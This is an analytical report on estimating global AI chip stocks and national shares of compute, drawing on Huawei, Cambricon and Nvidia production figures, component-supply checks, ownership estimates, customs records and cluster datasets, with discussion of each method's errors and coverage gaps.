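The estimates for 2025 differ more in total compute than in the number of chips. Bernstein, a brokerage, expected equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues expected mostly 910Cs. Bloomberg reported a figure of about 300,000 for the 910C alone, and the US Commerce Department gave 200,000 for Ascend chips of all kinds.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100e |
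|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| Mizuho | | | 700,000 | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 | | |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 | |

The H100e figures for Patel and colleagues and for Bernstein are their chip counts converted with Epoch's performance ratios. Patel and colleagues' total is 15% above Bernstein's in chips but about 40% above it in compute, because it has a larger share of 910Cs, which are more than twice as fast as 910Bs.

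Epoch's estimate doesn't independently confirm the similar one from Patel and colleagues, since Epoch says it relied on SemiAnalysis for the 910C because of that firm's greater detail and expertise. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would fit the evidence of a large foreign stockpile, and both numbers could then be roughly right. Estimates for 2024 were similarly split. Most analysts estimated 400,000–450,000 910Bs, but the Financial Times reported 200,000, a number that also appears in Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

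The forecasts for 2026 are further apart. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out and domestic memory to support only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources spoke of plans for about 600,000, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. A year after Patel and colleagues' forecast, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, made up as follows:

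| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts nearly agree on Chinese HBM, at around a quarter of a million chips, but differ on everything else. Patel and colleagues left smuggling out of their forecast and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei nevertheless designed the 950PR around slower memory, for the stage when a model reads the user's prompt and memory speed matters less.

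Epoch's estimate also has weak points. Half of the total comes from a media report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. Epoch inferred the smuggled quantities from unusually high sales at two Samsung distributors, converted to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and calls this part highly speculative. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure also reflects Huawei's plans, so the match is weak evidence of what its factories achieve.

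The 1.5 million Ascends provide 880,000 H100e of compute, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the extreme of Epoch's intervals. The percentage also depends on which chips Nvidia sells. Epoch assumes that these are mainly B300s and the newer, faster Rubin chips, but notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. If all 5.9 million chips were B300s, they would provide about 15 million H100e, and the same Huawei output would be 6% of Nvidia's.

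### Cambricon and the smaller Chinese designers

Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, is easier to count because it is a listed company and publishes unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. From this total, Epoch AI subtracted the small, cheap chips that Cambricon sells for use outside data centers. These brought in 3.39 million yuan at about 471 yuan each, so there were roughly 7,200 of them. The other 110,000 were Siyuan 590 accelerators, each equal to about 0.26 H100e, or some 29,000 H100e in total.

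Cambricon sold about 25,000 accelerators in 2024, a figure that can be partly checked against purchases by its largest customer. That customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of revenue, and according to separate reporting, ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, or 80% of the total. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Other Chinese designers, including Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, are also increasing production, but there are no comparable public counts for them.

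### Checking the totals against components

Component supply limits American chip designers as well as Huawei, so Epoch AI uses it to check its sales figures for the American companies. The check is more informative when the component is scarcer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. But they used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs also use them.

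If the estimated sales for a quarter would require 95% of that quarter's HBM supply, actual sales could have exceeded the estimate by only about 5%, unless companies used stored memory or the supply figure is wrong. If the same sales would require only 11% of the logic wafer supply, there would be enough wafers for actual sales to have been nine times the estimate.

This check can rule out an estimate that requires more components than existed, but an estimate within that limit can still be too high, because other buyers may have taken the remaining supply. Timing also complicates the check, because suppliers use up the components months before a designer records the sale. Epoch therefore assigns components to the quarter in which chipmakers consumed them.

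The Trainium2 episode is a good reason to take component evidence seriously. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used Amazon's share of TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2s for that year. You and colleagues knew of the forecast but thought it looked too low given their evidence from the two campuses. Because Amazon's figure of 1.4 million also includes chips from 2024, it fits the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range, and it is far below the 2.5 million suggested by the campus evidence.

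The check is no longer independent for Nvidia in 2026, because Epoch AI derives its forecast of 5.9 million chips from memory supply, assuming that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them during that year. This is the latest published world total, but it will soon be out of date. If Nvidia does sell 23 million H100e in 2026, its sales alone will more than double the total.

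Epoch AI publishes intervals for individual chips and quarters but not for their sum. Most of these intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though Nvidia's are narrower. Treating Nvidia as 60% of the total gives a rough range. Its 12 million H100e, with an error of 17%, could be 10 to 14 million. The other 8 million, with an error of a factor of 1.5, could be 5 to 12 million. The world total would then be between about 16 and 26 million H100e. These limits are pessimistic because they assume that all the errors within each group go in the same direction.

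Nvidia accounts for most of the denominator. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e, Google at 976,000, AMD at 226,000, Amazon at 221,000 and Huawei at 132,000. A 10% error in Nvidia's figure would change that quarter's total by 6.6%. A 50% error in Huawei's would change the total by only 1.5%, but it would greatly change an estimate of the chips China makes for itself.

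The total leaves out several kinds of chip:

- **Older chips.** Epoch's counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most other designers.
- **Smaller designers.** Epoch omits most Chinese companies other than Huawei and Cambricon, along with Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq.
- **Some in-house chips.** Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, mostly slow ones, and Microsoft has deployed an unknown number.
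- **Consumer GPUs.** Gaming cards can run small AI models, but Epoch counts only chips sold for data centers.

Epoch AI believes that the families of AI chips missing from its total make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It doesn't subtract retired chips, which inflates the total, though probably not by much, because most of the stock was sold recently.

An omission that barely changes the world total can still matter for one country. If the smaller Chinese designers had sold 200,000 H100e that nobody counted, the world total would be 1% too low, but China's total of around 2 million would be about 10% too low. China's share of the world total would be too low by almost as much.

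## Assigning chips to countries from company accounts and customs records

Nvidia publishes its revenue by country, but these figures are an unreliable guide to where its chips are. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, dividing the world's AI chips among countries in proportion to this revenue would have put more Nvidia hardware in Singapore than in China.

### Revenue by country

Voronoi (2025) lists Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue as $61.3 billion from the United States, $23.7 billion from Singapore, $20.6 billion from Taiwan and $17.1 billion from China. If about 73% of this revenue came from AI computing hardware and each chip sold for $25,000, Singapore's 18% share would correspond to about 690,000 H100s.

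But Nvidia sorted the revenue by its customers' billing addresses, and many companies receive invoices in Singapore but have their chips shipped elsewhere. Nvidia puts shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue, which is at most $2.6 billion, or 76,000 H100s on the same assumptions. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, put the share below 1%. So at least $21 billion of the sales billed to Singapore were for goods that went to other countries, and the revenue table doesn't show which ones.

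*Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (seldon.report, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue went through its Singapore subsidiary, up 72%, which implies about $60 billion the year before. Both amounts are more than twice the $23.7 billion billed to customers in Singapore. They presumably include the subsidiary's sales to customers in other countries, so they are an even worse guide to where the chips are than the billing figure.

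In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began sorting revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. Customers based in the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of the year's $216 billion on that basis, or 69%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The Energy Mag describes the old basis as the shipping destination, but that can't be right, because Singapore's share would then have been under 2%. Joining the old and new series would show the US share rising from 47% to 69% in a year, but some of that rise could come from the change in definition.

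The new figures don't show where chips are either. In the *Segment Information* note to its accounts, Nvidia cautions that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the location of its customer's headquarters. If Dell buys chips from Nvidia and ships the finished servers to Malaysia, Nvidia records American revenue. The example is realistic. According to seldon.report, in November 2026 Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro, another American server maker, to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new US export rules.

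### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's ownership estimates assign chips to their final owners rather than to middlemen. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign than others because so many companies buy them. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, then uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers.

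Some of those estimates are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which also includes gaming cards. Data centers supplied about 88% of the total in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of all revenue becomes 19 ÷ 0.88, or about 21%, of data-center revenue. Epoch adjusted several shares for 2025:

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
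| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch adjusted the shares after checking them against other evidence. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which is hard to believe when AI was driving that spending up. Nvidia also said that large cloud providers, which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, made up about half of its data-center revenue for most of 2025. The 2024 shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, so Oracle would have had to account for the other 13%. That is as much as Meta, although Oracle's capital spending was half of Meta's. Epoch therefore raised the shares of Amazon and Google as well as Oracle's.

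Converting a customer's share of revenue into a number of chips requires adjusting for price, because the biggest customers pay less per chip. Suppose Nvidia sells 1 million flagship chips in a quarter and Microsoft supplies 21% of the revenue. At the average price, Microsoft would get 210,000 chips. If it pays 5% below the average, it gets 210,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 221,000.

Epoch assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon, and most of AMD's AI chips to Meta and Microsoft. For Chinese customers, it counts the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules, such as the H20, H800 and MI308X, along with earlier Nvidia A100 sales and every Huawei Ascend.

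Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining quarter or so belongs to a group that Epoch doesn't fully break down, including xAI, research laboratories and "neoclouds", which are newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has 850 MW of active data-center capacity. The group also includes what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, which refers to projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch finds that companies appear to own most of them.

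The five largest owners, all American, hold 71% of the world's AI compute, but the share located in the United States may be different. Large American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad, and Epoch's ownership estimates don't include where the chips are. If the five kept a fifth of their compute overseas (a hypothetical figure), their American sites would hold 57% of the world total. A US total would also have to include chips that other companies, including foreign ones, run in the United States. Chinese owners' chips are easier to place because Epoch thinks most of them are in China.

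### Following chips out of Taiwan

Customs records contain locations because someone files a declaration when goods cross a border. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026 and updated in November, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips end up in.

According to 何, Epoch traced advanced AI chips by relying on Taiwan's near-monopoly on packaging them. Nearly every such chip used outside Taiwan has been exported from there, including those that TSMC fabricates in the United States and sends to Taiwan for packaging.

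An analyst can follow the goods from Taiwan through each intermediate country to their final destination. Chips that stay in Taiwan don't appear in its export records, so the analyst must estimate Taiwan's own compute by subtracting exports from production.

One major trade database includes Taiwan under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out. An analyst who searches that database for Taiwan by name could miss the most important exporter.

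### What the product codes cover

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that almost all trading countries share. No six-digit code means "AI accelerator". The hardware is spread over several codes, depending on how far assembly has gone:

| Code | Official category | AI hardware it can include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips | Phone, car and PC processors |
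| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Boards with accelerators mounted | Cases, fans, ordinary circuit boards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator cards and some servers | Other add-on cards |

OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses code 8542.31 for processor chips and 8471.80 for servers, but its chip totals show why trade under a whole code is a poor measure of trade in AI chips. World imports under 8542.31 fell 15%, from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, as companies worked through excess inventory. Nvidia's data-center revenue roughly tripled over about the same period, but the total still fell because imports of other chips under the code were so much larger.

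Wider definitions make this worse. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods has roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to high-end servers, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) note that a substantial share of the trade in them is unrelated to AI. World Trade Atlas groups all integrated circuits with all computers and their parts, which gives exports of about $1.55 trillion in 2024. Nvidia's total revenue for roughly the same year, including gaming cards, would be 8% of that figure.

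National customs codes can be more specific than the shared six-digit codes because countries add their own digits, for a total of ten in the United States. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes by whether the products go into building or running AI infrastructure. By this measure, AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports grew by 3%. The classification works well for tracking the boom, but AI infrastructure includes much more than accelerators, so the 23% is not a sound basis for estimating chip numbers.

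### Separating AI servers from ordinary ones

Price is the most useful clue for telling AI servers from ordinary ones within a customs code, since AI servers cost many times as much. If the records give both the total value and the number of machines, an analyst can estimate the share that are AI servers.

Suppose a country imports 10,000 servers for $1.2 billion, and an AI server costs $500,000 while an ordinary one costs $10,000. If all 10,000 were ordinary, they would cost $100 million. Each AI server adds $490,000 to that total, so the extra $1.1 billion implies about 2,240 AI servers, which make up 22% of the imported servers and 94% of their value.

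The result isn't very sensitive to the price of ordinary servers. Doubling that price to $20,000 lowers the number of AI servers by 7%, to about 2,080. The price of AI servers matters far more. At $400,000 each, there would be about 2,820.

When the records contain only values, an analyst can instead assume that imports of ordinary computers have stayed at their level from before the AI boom and that all growth since then is AI servers. If server imports were $200 million a month in 2021 and are $1 billion a month now, the estimate is $800 million of AI servers a month. This would be too high if the country had also been buying more ordinary servers, and too low if AI servers had replaced ordinary ones in companies' budgets.

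### Mexico and the danger of counting twice

Many chips reach the United States inside servers assembled in Mexico. According to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, a study by the bank Banamex found that Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%. Mexico led in the second quarter. China, which supplied 60% of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017, was down to 2%.

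Mexico also imports servers from Taiwan, worth $28.4 billion according to S&P Global (2026). Taiwan's share of all Mexican imports rose from 2.1% in 2019 to 13.4% in the year to June 2026. Some of these servers may stay in Mexican data centers, but most probably don't, because Mexico exports so many servers to the United States.

Adding up every country's imports would count many chips twice. Suppose Taiwan sends Mexico $6 billion of accelerator boards, and Mexican factories build them into servers worth $8 billion and ship them all to the United States. Imports by the two countries total $14 billion, but that figure includes the same $6 billion of boards twice.

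Subtracting exports from imports only partly fixes this. If Mexico imports $6 billion of AI hardware and exports $8 billion, it appears to hold minus $2 billion. The extra $2 billion covers the processors, memory, cases and labor that Mexican factories added. An analyst has to remove that added value, or convert both flows into chip counts, before subtracting. The calculation then correctly assigns no chips to Mexico and all of them to the United States.

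Waugh finds that Mexico is a key US trading partner for AI-related exports as well as imports. If some of those exports are components that come back inside servers, they enter US import records a second time.

Re-exports, which are goods that leave a country in much the same state as they arrived, cause similar problems. Hong Kong led the world in imports of processor chips in 2023, according to OEC, because it re-exports so many of them. Chips can also pass through the United States, since the license that Nvidia received in February 2026 requires H200s for Chinese customers to pass inspection there before delivery. Each of those chips could appear as a US import, which would inflate the US total unless the analyst also found the export.

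The customs offices at either end of a shipment often record it differently. Exporters usually declare the last destination they know of, while importing countries usually record where the goods were made. Taiwan might therefore list a server as an export to Hong Kong while mainland China lists the same server as an import from Taiwan. Comparing the two records, known as mirror data, can reveal the mismatch, but the analyst still has to decide which one to believe.

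### From dollars to compute

Customs values are mostly in money, so an analyst has to work out what the money bought:

**H100e = customs value × accelerators' share of the value ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip**

Take $10 billion of AI servers. If the rest of the server adds 38% to the cost of its chips, as in one breakdown of an H100 server, the chips account for $7.2 billion. The compute depends on which chips they are:

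| Chips in the servers | Price per chip | Compute from $10 billion of servers |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $43,000 | 420,000 H100e |
| H100 | $25,000 | 290,000 H100e |
| H20 | $11,400 | 95,000 H100e |

The same import figure can mean four times as much compute if the servers contain GB300s instead of H20s. Customs declarations rarely identify the chip model, so analysts have to infer it from the date and the destination. In mid-2024, for example, legal shipments of Nvidia chips to China were mostly H20s.

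Estimates of computing power based on customs values can depend heavily on which chip's price is used for the conversion. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a sticker price of over $35 billion, according to a Reuters story carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the price of GB300 chips, $35 billion would buy 2 million H100e, about as much as Epoch's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025. But the RTX Pro 5500 is a less powerful card that complies with export rules, and an analyst could not tell from the customs value that it needs a different conversion.

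Google's TPUs create an error in the other direction. At Google's price, a dollar buys more than three times as much compute in TPU v7s as it does in GB300s. An analyst who converted all spending to compute at Nvidia's prices would count less than a third of the TPUs' real speed and so understate the compute of the countries where Google puts them.

Prices also rise when chips are scarce. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by late October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. If importers declared the new price and an analyst divided the total declared value by the old one, the estimated number of chips would be about three times too high.

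Estimates can avoid the price problem by using customs data only for countries' shares and taking the total amount of compute from chip sales. If a country received 10% of the world's AI servers by value in a period when chipmakers sold 5 million H100e, it would be assigned 500,000 H100e. The prices cancel out as long as every country buys the same mix of chips. China buys a different mix, so its share would still need a separate correction.

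### Chips that never cross a border

A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center leaves no customs record, so figures for domestic production have to come from analysts' supply-side estimates for Huawei and Cambricon. Domestic chips have become a more important part of China's total. When Epoch AI launched its ownership data in April 2026, it found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the past year as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed.

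Imports and domestic production can overlap. Huawei built many of its Ascend chips around logic dies from TSMC, and those dies had to be brought into China. An analyst who counts them as imported AI chips and then adds Huawei's production counts them twice. Foreign memory for the Ascends is less of a problem because customs offices classify memory separately from processors.

### The shares of the United States and China

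Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, with the remaining 18% or so in the rest of the world. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

Suppose chipmakers sold 9 million H100e in the first half of 2026, which is only a guess, on top of the 20 million they had sold by the end of 2025. The United States would have received 7 million of the 9 million, or 78%. To reach 72% of the combined 29 million, or 20.9 million, it would also need 13.9 million of the earlier 20 million, or 69%. On these assumptions, the American share of new compute has risen by about nine percentage points.

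The same source also cites an earlier Epoch estimate that the United States held about 75% of the world's frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 69% figure, because frontier capacity is presumably a narrower category than all AI chips.

The United States accounts for 69% of Nvidia's revenue by customers' headquarters, 71% of compute by owner and 72% of compute by location. These shares are similar, but they measure different things. The 71% includes American companies' chips in Europe and Asia, which the 72% leaves out. The revenue share measures dollars rather than compute and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums. If American companies moved a tenth of the world's compute from Virginia to Norway, only the location share would change.

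### Whether the 10% includes smuggled chips

In its summary of the result, Epoch AI says that China's 10% includes domestic chips but doesn't mention smuggled ones. Its ownership explorer has a separate category for smuggled chips, which users have to switch on.

Customs data can't cleanly include or exclude smuggled hardware, because it depends on what the smugglers declare. If a server enters Malaysia legally and then goes to China, where the importer declares it, an analyst using Chinese import records will count it as Chinese compute, even though the shipment broke US law. Juniewicz found that China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports, so some diverted hardware probably reaches official Chinese statistics. If nobody declares the server on its way out of Malaysia or into China, it stays in Malaysia's total. If the importer declares it as something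 else, such as ordinary computer parts, it may not count as AI hardware in any country.

It is safest to assume that the 10% figure includes an unknown number of the smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 is about 2% of a world total of 29 million. If the 10% included none of them, China's true share would be about 12%. The 5% ownership figure excludes all smuggled chips, which is one reason it is lower.

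### The chips in Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs territory, so goods can enter Hong Kong without being imported into mainland China. For example, Reuters reported in a November 2026 story carried by AsiaOne that roughly 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing has yet to approve large-scale imports to the mainland.

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to 600,000 H100e. None of it appears in mainland China's import records. Including it in a combined total for the mainland and Hong Kong would raise China's share from 10% to about 12%, again assuming a world total of 29 million H100e. Leaving it out gives a more accurate picture of how much AI China can train or run today.

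The chips are also unlikely to be first used where they are now. In August, the Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relayed a Financial Times report that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s off the mainland and was directing the chips to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. At 700 watts per chip, doubled to cover the rest of the site's power use, 600,000 H200s would need about 840 MW.

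Export licenses would have been an even worse guide to China's compute than imports. In the six months to May 2026, the US Commerce Department licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to House committee records cited by Crawford. Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 H200s, according to a July report in The Information relayed by AsiaOne. Reuters described even smaller deliveries, with several large internet companies having received about 10,000 chips each and small quantities having arrived through intermediaries.

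The stockpile can also make customs and sales data disagree. A customs office records chips when they arrive, whoever owns them, while Epoch's sales figures exclude chips that Nvidia hasn't sold. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. If those are mostly the chips now in Hong Kong and Nvidia still owns them, an analyst who divides Hong Kong's imports by Epoch's world sales total would count them in the numerator but not the denominator.

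## Lists of known clusters and what they leave out

Customs records can place chips in a country but not in a particular building. Another method is to look for every reported large AI cluster, estimate the size of each, and add up the results by country. The total is a minimum, because a country may have clusters that nobody has found.

The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993, was for a long time the main list of known clusters, but it is a poor guide to AI compute. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and cloud companies have little reason to tie up an expensive cluster running the ranking's speed test. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models rarely need. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because it has GPUs and Fugaku doesn't.

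### How a cluster gets an entry

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled the first large public dataset of AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, plus separate searches for each country and year. They used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, merged repeated mentions, and checked the resulting 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They also drew on the Top500, GPU rental marketplaces and published accounts of how companies trained their models. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

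To qualify, a cluster had to have AI chips on one continuous campus and at least 1% of the peak speed of the largest cluster known when it started up. Sources are often vague about size. If a company announced "thousands" of chips, for example, the researchers chose a plausible number and recorded their reasoning.

The dataset had 825 entries, but only 470 of them counted toward the national totals. The researchers removed the rest in this order:

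| Reason for removal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 |
| Possibly the same cluster as another entry | 92 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 |
| Existence or size too doubtful | 15 |
| Planned but not yet running | 113 |

Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, treats an entry as a possible duplicate if it sees more than about a one-in-four chance that the entry describes a cluster already on the list. It keeps whichever of the two entries has more information. It also grades how likely each cluster is to exist roughly as described, and includes only those graded "confirmed" or "likely" in the totals. It counts a cluster as existing once at least 80% of its chips are available for use.

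Chips at expanded sites can be counted twice. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), an upgrade gets a new entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. The old entry stays in the database with a link to the new one. If a site opens with 100,000 H100s and later doubles in size, an analyst who adds both entries will count 300,000 chips instead of 200,000.

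### What the first dataset found

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the listed performance and China about 15%. Pilz and colleagues also give totals of 850,000 H100e for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union.

The United States had five times as much compute as China according to the percentages, but nearly eight times as much according to the H100e totals. The percentages compare 16-bit speeds, while the H100e totals use each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits. Many of the Chinese entries probably have no 8-bit speed on record, so they count for relatively less in the H100e totals.

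China's share was about 20% at the start of 2019 and 40% at the start of 2022. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real, because their list was so incomplete that adding one large machine could noticeably change the shares.

The dataset contained an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch's later figures for chip sales suggest the share was near the lower end of that range. Chipmakers had sold a little under 10 million H100e by the end of 2024, and the dataset's American, Chinese and EU entries total about 1 million.

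### How uneven coverage distorts shares

Coverage is the share of the true total that a dataset contains, so an analyst who knows the coverage can work back to the total:

**true stock = listed stock ÷ coverage**

Suppose countries A and B each have 1 million H100e. If the list contains 30% of A's stock and 10% of B's, it will show 300,000 H100e for A and 100,000 for B. Country A will appear to have 75% of their combined compute when it has half. Low coverage alone doesn't distort shares. If the list contained 10% of both stocks, it would show 100,000 H100e for each country, and the shares would be right.

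Dividing by coverage corrects the distortion only if the coverage figures are accurate. Pilz and colleagues put coverage at 10–20% for China and think it was similar for the United States. If coverage was 10% for the United States and 20% for China, the true stocks were 8.5 million and 550,000 H100e, a ratio of 15 to 1. If those percentages were reversed, the stocks were 4.25 million and 1.1 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The uncertainty in coverage alone therefore allows almost a fourfold range in the American lead.

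Coverage of individual companies varied far more than this. Pilz and colleagues compared their entries with public estimates of the Nvidia chips that several companies had bought by the end of 2024:

| Company | Estimated chips | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
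| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

Coverage also varied by chip type. The dataset included 20–37% of all H100s but under 4% of Google's TPUs, since Google had little reason to publicize clusters built for its own use. Governments are usually more open about their machines than companies are, so a country whose AI chips are mostly in public supercomputers will look bigger on a list like this than one with the same number of chips in private data centers.

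### Why Chinese clusters are hard to list

Chinese owners have had good reasons to stop announcing their machines. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, after a Chinese supercomputer was announced, the United States often sanctioned the companies and computing centers involved. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, the year the United States first restricted exports of AI chips. Anyone using smuggled chips has an even stronger reason not to disclose them.

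The announcements that do appear are often hard to use. Some give a computing speed without the numerical precision or the type of chip. Others give one total for a computing zone with several campuses, or a number of server racks, which analysts can't easily convert into a number of chips.

The people who compile the lists also withhold information to protect their sources. Pilz and colleagues kept their method for finding Chinese clusters private because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. Epoch hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips is listed as 10,000 and one of 15,000 as 20,000. The rounding errors partly cancel over many entries, but they could badly distort the total for a single province or company.

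Secrecy reduced coverage of China less than one might expect. The number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose in 2024. The dataset covered 14% of the research firm IDC's national total for China in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Coverage was this high despite the poor coverage of ByteDance because many Chinese entries list a speed but not the chips that produced it.

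Federal Reserve staff treat their Chinese series as a lower bound, and their data support this. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* puts listed Chinese capacity at 349 exaflops in December 2024 and 359 in July 2025, with no values in between. That is growth of 3% in seven months, while listed American capacity grew by 52%, from 919 to 1,401 exaflops. The Chinese figure probably grew so little because Epoch's researchers found few of the clusters that China built in 2025.

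Even this lower bound may be too high. For the end of 2024, Pilz and colleagues counted only 146 exaflops of Chinese capacity in an earlier version of the same dataset, less than half the Federal Reserve's figure. Epoch may have added Chinese clusters since then, or the Federal Reserve staff may have used a different numerical precision or kept entries that Pilz and colleagues filtered out. If some of those entries were duplicates, the Federal Reserve's figure overstates the capacity of the known clusters.

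### The list that replaced it

Epoch AI renamed its dataset of GPU clusters and last updated it in March 2026. *GPU clusters* now describes the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to a newer list of AI data centers. The old list relied mainly on reports from owners and journalists. Epoch checks each site on the new list against satellite images and permits.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first version, which had 13 American sites with 2.5 million H100e. Coverage has since tripled:

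| Date | Sites | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | over 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Late November and early December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For the last row, Epoch AI's *Data centers* gives the number of sites and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the coverage, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

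*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July the sites, which were operating or under construction, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. If 12 million were 27% of the total, the world would have had about 44 million H100e. But chipmakers had probably sold only about 29 million by mid-year, and 27% of that is about 8 million.

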